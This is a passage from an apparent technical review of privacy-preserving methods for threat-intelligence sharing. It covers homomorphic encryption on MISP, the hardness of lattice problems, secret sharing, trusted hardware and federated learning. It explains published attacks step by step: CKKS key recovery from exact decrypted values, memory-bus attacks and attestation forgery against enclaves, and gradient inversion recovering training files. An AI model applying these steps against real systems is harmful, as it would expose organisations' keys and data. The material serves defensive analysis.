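In the toy scheme, the secret 57 could be the sum of three members' shares: 20, 30 and 7. To decrypt the total, each member multiplies their share by $a = 23$, giving 460, 690 and 161. Anyone who saw these products could divide them by 23 to recover the shares, so each member adds a little fresh noise before publishing, giving, for example, 465, 687 and 165. These sum to 1,317, and $120 - 1317$ leaves 803, which still rounds to 8.

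If every member must take part in decryption, one broken server can block every result. A threshold version lets any $t$ of the $N$ members decrypt, using points on a curve as attribute-based encryption does. This is more robust, but any $t$ members who collude can open everyone's data.

In CKKS, a decrypted result can expose the secret key. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who has both a ciphertext and its exact decrypted value can calculate the key. In the toy example, if a member announces that the total is 8.09, everyone who has the ciphertext knows that the decrypted value was 809, noise included. They can then calculate that $23s$ equals $120 - 809$, or 311 modulo 1,000, and the only solution below 1,000 is $s = 57$. Announcing a total of 8 would have left a hundred possible values of $s$. Li and Micciancio recovered keys in this way from several widely used open-source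 libraries.

A company that keeps its decrypted score to itself is not at risk, but an analyst who reports a false alarm to the detector's host and quotes the exact score gives the host one of these equations. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the decrypted result before anyone else sees it. In 2022, Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell worked out how much noise is enough. Adding that much makes the result somewhat less precise. Guo and colleagues showed in 2024 that estimating the amount from typical calculations isn't safe, because an attacker can choose a calculation with more noise than usual and still recover the key. The exact schemes normally round the noise away, but they can also leak if the noise occasionally grows large enough to produce a wrong answer and an attacker learns of the error.

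### A computing service on top of MISP

Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues built multiparty homomorphic encryption into a system for communities that use MISP. They work at the Swiss company Tune Insight, the Swiss defence procurement agency's Cyber-Defence Campus and the university EPFL. Tune Insight develops the software as a product, so it has an interest in good results.

MIT's SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) was a simpler forerunner. It let companies compute joint statistics on cyber risk without disclosing their own figures. It could only count and add. Staff had to type the data into computers with no network connection, and a central party combined the keys and the data. One company entered its data in the wrong format, a kind of mistake that is hard to catch when nobody else may look at the input.

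The newer system takes its data directly from MISP, whose standard format avoids some of these errors. Each organisation keeps its own MISP server and runs a program next to it that fetches and encrypts the events. Training a model works as follows:

1. An authorised user chooses which data to use.
2. The program at each organisation fetches the matching events from the local MISP server.
3. The programs train a logistic regression together. They exchange only sums encrypted under the collective key.
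4. Every organisation stores the finished model, which is still encrypted.

To use the model, someone encrypts a new event under the collective key. The members compute the prediction and jointly re-encrypt it under that person's key, so nobody else can read it. Members can thus use a model whose parameters none of them can see, which attribute-based encryption can't offer. However, each prediction needs the other members' computers. This is fine for an analyst with a few events to assess but doubtful for a firewall, since the denial-of-service data in the study contain more than 20 million connections from a single day. The system can also release the decrypted model, which gives every recipient white-box access.

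The first of the study's three uses was a table of how often members had encountered each type of malware, such as Emotet or WannaCry, so that an organisation can compare its own numbers with the total. Encryption added a negligible amount to the databases' response time. The test used synthetic events, so it shows only that the calculation is fast.

For the second use, a model predicted the threat level of an event on MISP's scale from 1 to 4. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues took 1,048,576 addresses and URLs from a public feed maintained by the Luxembourg response team CIRCL and described each by 39 features. After training on 90% of them, the model predicted the threat level correctly for 96% of the rest. With 100,490 events and a feature selection from earlier work, accuracy was 91.8%, and both results were the same with and without encryption.

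The 96% result is evidence that encrypted training works, but only weak evidence that the model can predict danger. The feature with the largest weight was whether the event contained an MD5 file hash, followed by whether an analyst had marked the analysis as complete. In the other version, the week and month of the event had the largest weights. The model had mostly learned how analysts fill in MISP, and Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues warn against reading its prediction as an assessment of the incident's risk. One event can also contribute hundreds of addresses with the same threat level. If addresses from one event were in both the training and the test data, their threat level was easier to predict than that of addresses from a new event.

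The third use, detecting denial-of-service attacks, comes closest to a real need, because companies don't want to hand over their traffic records. The public data set has 88 fields per connection and about two connections of the rarer class for every 10,000 of the other. An earlier study had reduced this imbalance by adding artificial examples, generated by varying the real ones. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues tested how this affects a detector. On real test data, a model trained on real connections had an error rate of 0.50%, compared with 0.96% for one trained on a set with artificial examples. The second model looked much better on artificial test data, with an error rate of only 0.16%. Pooling real attacks from several organisations is therefore worth some effort.

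They then divided the real data equally among eight simulated organisations. When each had little data, such as 1,000 connections, the jointly trained model was clearly more accurate than the ones the organisations trained alone, and almost exactly as accurate as a model trained on all the data in one place. With enough data, all three kinds of model reached the same accuracy, so a large company with a long history of attacks would gain little from taking part. The equal split made joint training easier because it gave every simulated organisation the same mix of traffic. Real networks have different mixes, and the experiment didn't test how well joint training works under those conditions.

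In a test with ten simulated organisations on one 16-core machine and a network delay of 10 milliseconds, encrypted training took up to about ten times as long as the same joint training without encryption. The time grew in proportion to the amount of data. Memory use peaked at 13 gigabytes, mostly while the program generated keys for all ten organisations. Encryption slows training by a smaller factor on slower networks, because both versions spend most of their time waiting for messages.

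The messages are large because each ciphertext consists of two polynomials with up to 65,536 coefficients, and each coefficient takes up to thirty 8-byte numbers:

$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 30 \times 8 \approx 31 \text{ megabytes}.$$

The smallest settings need only 0.26 megabytes. Each member sends roughly one ciphertext's worth of data per training round, so with the largest settings, ten members and 100 rounds would produce more than 30 gigabytes of traffic. One ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, which reduces the data sent per number. Graphics cards and purpose-built chips can speed up the arithmetic on these polynomials, but they would help this system less than one where a single server does all the work, because they don't reduce the time spent waiting.

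The design protects a member's data even if all the other members collude, as long as everyone follows the protocol. Like Freudiger and colleagues, Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues expect members to behave honestly, since cheats would lose their reputation and membership. Protection against malicious members would require extra proofs and computation. As with totals of sightings, if only one member had an incident on a given day, that day's malware counts would expose that member. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues suggest adding noise as an optional protection against curious users. A system that runs on CKKS would need some noise anyway to protect the key.

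### How hard the underlying problems still are

All of these schemes are secure only if the mathematical problems behind them are hard to solve. Paillier depends on the difficulty of factoring $n$. In September 2026, two people factored record-size RSA challenge numbers within 16 days, both with the help of AI. The first number had 862 bits, which *New RSA number factored* estimates is equivalent to about 74 bits of security, so an attacker needs around $2^{74}$ steps. Weis (2026) factored the second, an 896-bit number, with Anthropic's model Claude, as described in *RSA-896*. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computation.

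A community that uses Paillier should treat 1,024-bit moduli as unsafe. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis considers keys of that length vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. Ordinary computers still cannot factor a 2,048-bit modulus. "Key length" can mean different things in different software. In ECLib, it is the length of each prime, so a setting of 1,024 produces a 2,048-bit modulus, but elsewhere the same number may refer to the modulus itself. Some published speed tests of additive schemes use short keys to save time, so their results are faster than a secure system would achieve.

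For lattice-based schemes, the most concrete security concern is sparse secrets. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2026) notes that many efficient homomorphic schemes use a secret key in which most of the numbers are zero. This reduces the computation needed for bootstrapping but makes the secret easier to guess. The schemes save further time by using Ring-LWE, a version of learning with errors whose equations have a regular structure. *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this structure by transforming one set of equations into many related sets and reusing the same computationally heavy preparation for all of them. For sparse secrets, this lowered security by up to 15 bits compared with the usual estimates.

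Hou and Jiang (2026), in *Careful with the Ring*, developed a similar attack and applied it to 16 recent parameter sets for homomorphic encryption. Twelve fell below their target of 128 bits of security. The attack improved on the best earlier one by up to 13 bits, a factor of about 8,000. These schemes are still far too strong for any computer to break, and larger parameters restore the margin but slow computation. Anyone who copies settings from an older paper should still recalculate them.

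The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October sounded more dramatic. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to work out what OpenAI's refutation means for Ring-LWE when the secret consists of zeros and ones. The resulting attack on a problem of size $N$ takes about

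$$2^{O(N/\sqrt{\log N})}$$

steps. This grows more slowly than exponential time, but the improvement would begin to pay off only at astronomically large sizes, and Smart presents it as a derivation for mathematicians to review and not as a practical attack. Separately, Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE*, proved that an algorithm can solve some versions of unstructured learning with errors in $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ steps. At $n = 65{,}536$, $\ln\ln n$ is only about 2.4, so the word "subexponential" alone tells a user little about real key sizes.

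Then, on 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that its AI had found for structured lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose members had seen the results in advance, gives its view in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of components, the algorithm's running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the degree (the length of each polynomial). This grows far more slowly than an exponential, but the formula leaves out enormous constants. Breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM, the lattice-based standard that Covercrypt uses, would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations with this algorithm. Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones.

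Experts disagree about how much this should worry people. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that nobody can still regard the structured problems as hard for quantum computers, although he saw no imminent danger. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson adds that the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of components, so the effect on real systems may depend on whether someone can reduce that growth. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty change is more likely to expose data than the attack is.

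None of these assessments covers homomorphic encryption, which may be more exposed than the standards. The new attack's advantage over older algorithms grows with the degree. The standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, and ML-KEM reaches higher security by adding components instead of raising the degree. Homomorphic schemes usually raise the degree, and the MISP system uses degrees from about 16,000 to 65,536. No published estimate seems to exist for such sizes, and it would be wrong to infer a break from the formula. Still, a community that needs its data to stay secret for decades has more reason to be cautious about homomorphic encryption than about ML-KEM. The use of structured lattices was already controversial. In June, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein wrote on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices, the kind behind the first fully homomorphic scheme.

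On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) attributes this to weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in some of the cryptography now in use and disclosed privately. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, but say that the post-quantum standards are not among them. One cryptographer takes the NSA's list of algorithms to check as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves are weaker than people thought, but the security firm Bitsight reads the list as only an inventory. Private set intersection often uses such curves, so communities that rely on it have reason to watch for details. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

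CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. But a new scheme protects only new data. In a joint computation, members can keep copies of the ciphertexts they receive from others, and no one can check that they have deleted them.

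## Splitting a computation among several parties or sealing it in hardware

A secret share on its own is only a random number, so a better attack can't make it readable, as it could a stored ciphertext. Secret sharing underlies much of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Secret sharing needs little computation but a lot of communication.

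A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. The processor computes on unencrypted data, so this is far faster than splitting the computation among several parties. But those sharing data have to trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine.

### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose Company A has a detector and Company B has a suspicious file. The detector is the small linear one from the extraction example, with its numbers doubled to avoid fractions, so its weights are 4 and −2 and its bias is 1. If the file's features are 3 and 2, the score is

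$$4 \times 3 - 2 \times 2 + 1 = 9,$$

and any positive score means "malicious". All calculations keep only the remainder after division by the prime 101. Remainders from 51 to 100 stand for negative numbers, so 97 means −4.

To share the weight 4, Company A picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 75, and sends it to Company B. It keeps 30, because 30 + 75 is 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101. Company B learns nothing about the weight from the 75, since any weight could have produced it. Company B shares its feature value, 3, in the same way, sending 50 to Company A and keeping 54.

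Adding numbers that are split into shares takes no communication. Company A adds its two shares and gets 80, and Company B adds its two and gets 28. These total 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101, and 7 is the sum of 4 and 3.

Multiplication is harder because $(30+75) \times (50+54)$ contains products such as $30 \times 54$, with one factor at each company. The companies therefore use a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. Neither company knows these numbers, but each holds a share of them:

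| Number | Company A's share | Company B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight $w = 4$ | 30 | 75 |
| Feature $x = 3$ | 50 | 54 |
| $a = 10$ | 60 | 51 |
| $b = 20$ | 15 | 5 |
| $c = 200$, which leaves 99 | 40 | 59 |

They multiply the weight by the feature as follows:

1. Each company subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $w$. They exchange the results, −30 and 24, and add them to get $w - a = -6$.
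2. They do the same with $x$ and $b$. The results, 35 and 49, add up to 84, so $x - b = -17$.
3. Both companies now know that $w = a - 6$ and $x = b - 17$, so

$$wx = c - 6b - 17a + 102.$$

4. Each company puts its own shares into this formula, and only Company A adds the 102. Company A gets $40 - 90 - 1020 + 102 = -968$, which leaves 42. Company B gets $59 - 30 - 867 = -838$, which leaves 71.

The new shares add up to 113, which leaves 12, the product of 4 and 3. The companies have seen −6 and −17, but because $a$ and $b$ are random, these numbers could have come from any weight and any feature. Each triple must be used only once, because reusing $a$ for a second weight would reveal the difference between the two weights when one published number is subtracted from the other.

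The companies use a second triple to multiply −2 by 2, and Company A adds the bias to its share. Their shares of the score now add up to 9. They can do all the multiplications in a layer in the same exchange of messages, and they can prepare triples before they know which file they will check.

### Why comparisons take longer than sums

A neural network also has to make comparisons, because between its layers it typically applies a function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Neither company can tell from its own share whether a score is positive. For example, if Company A holds 60, the score is 9 when Company B holds 50 and −9 when Company B holds 32.

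Andrew Yao proposed the first general solution, the garbled circuit, in the 1980s. Company A writes the comparison as a circuit of logic gates such as AND. It gives each wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts every gate's table so that two input labels unlock only the correct output label. Company B then works through the circuit without knowing which bits the labels represent.

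Company B must first get the labels for its own input bits without revealing those bits to Company A. It does this through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver picks one of several messages. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the others. Garbled circuits need very few rounds of messages, but they produce a lot of traffic because every bit becomes a label of typically 128 bits.

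*SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) compares numbers using shared bits instead. The companies start at the lowest bit and keep a running answer to whether the first number is smaller. At each position, one AND shows whether the first number has a 0 where the second has a 1. Another keeps the running answer if the two bits are equal. Each AND uses up a triple of bits, which the companies prepare with oblivious transfer. A 32-bit comparison takes 63 ANDs, whereas adding two 32-bit numbers takes no messages.

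Many of these ANDs also have to wait for the previous one. On a long-distance connection where a message takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, 32 successive steps take at least 0.64 seconds. On a local network with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, they take about 3 milliseconds. Thousands of comparisons run in parallel can share this waiting time, but they can't avoid it. Balla found that three earlier systems spent 61% to 76% of their running time on comparisons, which caused only 7% to 8% of the traffic.

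The comparison gives the companies shares of a bit that is 1 for a positive score and 0 for a negative one. They multiply this bit by the score to get shares of 9 if the score was 9, or shares of 0 if it was −9, without either company learning which. The shares then go into the next layer. After the last layer, Company A sends its share of the result to Company B, so only Company B learns the label.

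### How long real models take

Many systems combine methods. Balla uses homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums and shared bits for the comparisons. It encrypts the sums because the traffic then grows with the number of inputs and outputs instead of the number of weights. Labelling a picture with SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network of about 1.2 million parameters, took 2.8 seconds with a graphics card and 3.6 seconds without. The two parties exchanged 420 mebibytes of data, and the transfer alone would take 35 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

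Language models are much larger. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, without exposing the inputs, the model or both. They give these figures for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each row covers one token, which is a word or part of a word:

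| System | Parties | Time | Traffic | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | Graphics cards, preparation not included |
| PUMA | Three | 164 s | 2.1 GB | Local network at 20 gigabits per second |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 s | 5.6 GB | Ordinary processors |

SIGMA looks fastest partly because its reported time excludes preparation. For each query, a dealer must first supply between 255 and 419 gigabytes of keys. Sending them at 9.4 gigabits per second would take four to six minutes, much longer than the query itself. Das and colleagues warn against ranking such systems by their published results. They found only one directly comparable pair out of 1,891 possible pairs.

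With PUMA, a 300-token summary of an incident report would take almost 14 hours, not counting the time the model needs to read the report. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) modestly improved the leading approach of SIGMA's kind, making it 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast and its keys 20% to 24% smaller. The largest ordinary language model that anyone has run under full protection has 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024, according to Das and colleagues. The largest models in use have more than a trillion.

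### Joint statistics on attacks and outages

These tests used pictures and text. *SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2009), an early system for network security data, let organisations split their data into shares and send them to a smaller group of servers, which did the calculations. The organisations could run these servers themselves or have outsiders run them.

One protocol revealed a security alert only if enough organisations had reported it and its combined weight was high enough. The servers could check that no organisation entered the same alert twice. Without this check, an organisation could enter an alert repeatedly until it was one report short of the threshold, then see whether anyone else reported it. The check doesn't stop an organisation from entering an invented alert once.

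With up to 25 organisations and 30 alerts each, a run took less than 3.5 minutes, so the system could keep up with five-minute batches. The running time grew with the square of the number of alerts, which makes this protocol unsuitable for lists like the 144,000 addresses that Arpaci and colleagues later compared. Simple sums scaled much better, with traffic counts for 65,535 network ports added up in less than 1.5 minutes.

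Burkhart and colleagues also tested the statistics on 11 days of traffic from 17 customers of the Swiss research network. The period included the Skype outage of August 2007, when a Windows update restarted many computers and their Skype programs began searching for new contacts. On average, unusual traffic stood out only in the joint figures for 65.6% of its duration, and only in an organisation's own figures for 14.1%. One of the most affected organisations could have been warned almost a day earlier. Another would have received a false alarm, because it had banned Skype.

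In a speed test with five servers, SEPIA did 82,730 multiplications, 2,070 equality tests or 86 less-than comparisons a second. Suppose the first layer of a malware detector has 100 neurons, each of which uses all 2,381 features of the EMBER data set. As a rough estimate from these rates, the 238,100 multiplications would take almost three seconds and the 100 comparisons a little over one. Even on hardware from that time, this would be fast enough for an analyst with one suspicious file, but not for a busy mail server.

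Slow participants delay everyone else. When Burkhart and colleagues moved one calculation from a local network to computers around the world, it took 37 seconds instead of 25. With some slower computers in the group, it took 110 seconds.

### If servers collude, cheat or drop out

SEPIA keeps the data secret as long as fewer than half the servers collude. With five servers, two that pool their shares can't recover any of the data, but three can recover all of it. Simple additive sharing, as in the two-company example, is safer against collusion, but one missing party stops the calculation. Splitting a decryption key among all members involves the same trade-off.

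SEPIA's shares are points on a curve, like those in attribute-based encryption, so three of the five servers can reconstruct a result. Burkhart and colleagues write that the calculation can also continue with three. This is true for addition, but SEPIA's multiplication needs all five, because the product of two curves takes five points to determine. The remaining servers would first have to rebuild the missing shares, and the software did not include a way to do this.

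A dealer who supplies the triples is one more party that could collude. In the example, the dealer knows that $a$ is 10. If Company B tells the dealer that $w - a$ is −6, they can work out Company A's weight. The companies can avoid this by making the triples themselves, which takes more computation and traffic.

Most systems also assume semi-honest parties. Among those that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 make this assumption and only four protect against malicious parties. In the example, Company A could subtract 20 from its share of the final score. Company B would then see −11 instead of 9 and conclude that the malicious file was benign. Protocols that protect against malicious parties usually attach a secret check value to each share so that the other parties notice such a change, but these checks make the protocols slower.

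Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues chose multiparty homomorphic encryption for MISP partly because the traffic between parties usually limits secret sharing to three or four of them. The more recent *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests larger groups, of 11 to 63 parties. It also replaces one step of an earlier protocol because that step leaked private data.

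Adding servers makes the data safer only if different people control them. A sharing centre, a university and a government response team could each run one. If all three hire the same contractor to administer their servers, that contractor can combine the shares and recover the data.

### Running a model without reading it

With a trusted execution environment, Company A can send its detector to Company B without letting Company B read it. The processor isolates the protected program's memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel and AMD server processors also encrypt this memory, so someone who inspects the memory chips sees only ciphertext.

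Company A still needs to know that its model will end up in such an environment. Remote attestation provides the evidence. The processor signs a report that identifies the protected program, and Company A checks the signature before it sends anything secret. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, describe how this works with a newer technology from the chip designer Arm:

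1. Company B downloads a software package that both companies trust. It contains an operating system and the code to run the model.
2. Company B's computer starts the package in a protected area called a realm. The computer's main system still decides how much processor time the realm gets, but can no longer read or change its contents.
3. The realm opens an encrypted connection to Company A and sends an attestation report.
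4. Company A checks that the report matches the expected software, then sends the model.
5. Company B passes files to the realm and receives the model's answers.

Company B's files never leave its machine. Attestation shows only which program is running, so both companies still have to trust that the program does what it should.

Company B can also still query the model, so model extraction and membership inference remain possible. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) defines the goal as giving a client no more power than it would have over a model on someone else's server. The protected program can count the queries or check them for signs of extraction without Company A reading them, which removes the privacy problem of monitoring. But a program at one company can't detect an attack spread over many members' accounts.

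The query count has to survive a restart, so the program seals it and stores it on Company B's disk. Sealing encrypts data under a key that only the same program on the same processor can recover. Company B can't read or edit the count, but it could replace it with an older copy that has a lower count. Hanzlik and colleagues point out that preventing this requires a separate safeguard, such as a hardware counter that can't go backwards.

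The roles can also be reversed. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues describe TrustAV, a cloud service that scans customers' files for malware inside protected environments, so the cloud operator can't read them. TrustAV had to limit its memory use because early versions of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) gave programs only about 90 megabytes as of 2018. Intel has since dropped SGX from processors for personal computers, so a vendor can't rely on it to protect a detector on employees' laptops.

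### What the Arm study measured

Abdollahi and colleagues compared eight models, from a 9-megabyte image classifier to a chatbot with 1.1 billion parameters, running in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine. Running a model in a realm took 17% to 22% more processor instructions. Passing data in and out took up to 133% more work, but made up only a small part of the total.

No hardware with Arm's new feature was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues counted instructions in Arm's simulator. The simulator doesn't reproduce delays such as waiting for memory, and they call the results preliminary. Realms also couldn't yet use graphics cards securely, a limitation that matters more for a large language model than for a small detector.

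They then ran membership inference attacks on two image classifiers. The attacker had white-box access in an ordinary virtual machine but could see only labels in a realm. The restriction reduced the attack's success by an average of 12.4 percentage points for one classifier and 4.2 for the other, or 8.3 overall. But the individual results for the second classifier average 4.8, which would make the overall figure 8.6.

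The results behind the average vary widely across the 18 tests. In three of them, the attack did better with only labels than with the whole model, probably because the white-box attack needed more data than the attacker had. Giving an attacker the whole model can't make its training data safer, since the attacker can still use only the labels. In two other tests, the label-only attack did no better than guessing, and these two account for almost 40% of the total reduction.

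When the attacker had as much data as the model's owner, the label-only attack still succeeded 69% to 86% of the time. A realm therefore does not replace protections for the training data, and its clearer benefit is hiding the model's parameters.

### Attacks through the memory connection

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks in which someone with physical access places a device between a server's processor and its memory. In WireTap, the device only observes the encrypted traffic. The affected processors always encrypt a given value at a given memory location to the same ciphertext, so an attacker can build a dictionary of known values and their ciphertexts, much like the one used to reverse a hashed address. In Battering RAM, the device redirects memory accesses, which lets an attacker read and change protected data. The Hacker News (2025) put the equipment cost at about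 $1,000 for WireTap and less than $50 for Battering RAM.

TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, though the attacker must also control the operating system.

These attacks can expose the keys that sign attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged a report that passed Intel's check at the highest trust level. If Company B did the same, Company A would accept the report and send its model to an ordinary program that could save a copy.

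Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent such attacks, as it had said in 2021, and that it would not list them as a vulnerability. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no firmware updates. This position is little help to Company A, because Company B owns the machine and can open it at any time. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, even though their design puts the model on the untrusted client's own device.

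The risk is smaller in a well-guarded data centre that neither company can enter. Intel advises anyone who relies on a machine to find out how well its owner protects it physically. It also says that owners can prove during attestation which machines are theirs, so Company A could accept only machines from a provider it trusts. On some newer processors, an additional integrity check helps against attacks like Battering RAM.

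Some attacks need no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious cloud host inferred data from protected virtual machines by watching how they used shared parts of the processor, such as its caches. A decision tree could leak data this way if it reads different parts of memory for different files. Intel says programmers can prevent such leaks by writing software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. For a decision tree, this can mean evaluating every branch, as under homomorphic encryption. The extra work reduces the hardware's speed advantage over encryption.

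### Choosing between the two

Splitting the computation can be fast enough for a small detector when an analyst has only a few files to check, and it doesn't depend on any one manufacturer. A large language model that reads whole incident reports currently needs trusted hardware, preferably in a data centre that neither party controls.

| | Split among parties | Sealed in hardware |
|---|---|---|
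| Trust | Too few parties collude to recover the data, and in most systems all follow the protocol | The manufacturer, the protected software and everyone with physical access |
| Speed | About 3 seconds for a small image classifier, and 23 seconds to 14 minutes per token for a language model | 17% to 22% more instructions in Arm's simulator |
| Model size | Up to 13 billion parameters for ordinary language models under full protection | 1.1 billion parameters in the Arm study, with available memory as the main limit |

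## Training a model together without pooling the data

Splitting the training of a detector among several parties requires a lot of communication between them, and trusted hardware helps only if everyone trusts the machine. Federated learning needs less communication and less trust. Each organisation keeps its files and traffic records on its own computers, trains the model there, and sends out only an update, meaning the changes that training made to the parameters.

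### One round with three organisations

Suppose a bank, a hospital and a water company train a malware detector together. They have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 labelled files. In federated averaging, the standard method, one round works as follows:

1. A coordinating server sends everyone the current model.
2. Each organisation trains it on its own files for a number of steps.
3. Each organisation sends its new parameters back.
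4. The server averages them, weighting each organisation by its number of files.

If organisation $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ files and arrives at the parameters $w_k$, the new shared model is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k.$$

If training moves one parameter to 2 at the bank, 1 at the hospital and 5 at the water company, the weighted average is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 2$. The server sends this value to all three, and the next round begins.

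The water company's 5 has almost disappeared. If the company faces attacks on industrial equipment that the others never see, 5 may well have been the right value for its traffic. Members of a sharing community often differ in this way. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists traffic volumes, device types, services and attack categories among the differences. The more steps each member trains before averaging, the further its parameters drift towards values that fit its own traffic, and the average may not suit any of them. A variant called FedProx penalises each member's model for moving away from the shared one.

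### How well joint training detects attacks

Joint training usually beats training alone on attacks that a member has not met, and usually does somewhat worse than pooling the data. *Federated Cyber Defense* (2025) tested ransomware detection with data from four servers that had different disks. *AndroIDS* (2025) looked for intrusions on Android phones, with data spread evenly or unevenly over the participants. *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (2026) scored each organisation's detector on its own traffic and on other organisations' traffic. The F1 scores were:

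| Test | Trained alone | Federated | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0.943 to 0.957 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Intrusions, own traffic | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| Intrusions, others' traffic | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Android, even data | – | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Android, uneven data | – | 0.86 | 0.94 |

An organisation's own model did better than the federated one on the organisation's own traffic, but the federated model did better on traffic the organisation had not seen. The scores for federated and pooled training on others' traffic match to four decimals on all five measures, which may be a copying mistake. The paper's own method keeps some layers of the network local or regional and shares the rest. It scored 0.990 on own traffic and 0.965 on others', so it avoided the loss on familiar traffic but gave up about half of the gain on unfamiliar traffic. An organisation with enough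 computing power could instead run both the local and the federated detector.

The largest improvement comes from payment fraud detection, a neighbouring field. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), the average F1 score rose from 0.643 for models that banks trained alone to 0.903 for the federated model, and the banks got much better at recognising types of fraud missing from their own data. Threat intelligence sharing communities hope for the same effect, but results for payment fraud may not carry over to malware.

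Training together helps less with rare attacks. *Federated Learning in the Wild* (2025) compared several methods with 15 participants of unequal size. F1 scores were above 0.9 for most attacks, but every method had trouble with three kinds of denial-of-service attack that were scarce in the training data. The paper suggests the cause may be the weighting, which favours participants with more data, as in the water company's case.

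### Reading a file out of an update

*SeCTIS* (Arikkat, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2025) presents a threat intelligence system that trains a model without a central server, and says the system guarantees data privacy because members share only model parameters. But sharing only parameters doesn't guarantee privacy. Each member calculates its update from its own data, and in the simplest case anyone who has the update can reverse the calculation to recover the data. Randomly chosen members check the others' updates before the system combines them, so those members would have the chance to try this.

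The reversal uses the gradient. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and training moves the parameter a small step the other way. Take a single linear layer, which computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from a file's features $x$. If $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $z$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial L / \partial w}{\partial L / \partial b} = x.$$

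The detector from the extraction example has weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. A member trains it on one malicious file with features 1 and 2. The detector's confidence is 0.6225 and the correct label is 1, so for a logistic regression $g = 0.6225 - 1 = -0.3775$. The weight gradients are −0.3775 and −0.7551, and the bias gradient is −0.3775. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives 1 and 2, the file's features. The negative bias gradient also shows that the member labelled the file malicious. If the member sends the new parameters after one step instead of the gradient, the step size cancels in the division, so the result is the same.

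*Inverting Gradients* (2020) proved that an attacker can reconstruct the input of any fully connected layer (one in which every neuron uses every input) from the gradient a member sends, regardless of the layers after it. For other networks, an attacker can use gradient matching, which means starting with a random record, calculating the gradient it would produce, and adjusting the record until its gradient matches the one the member sent.

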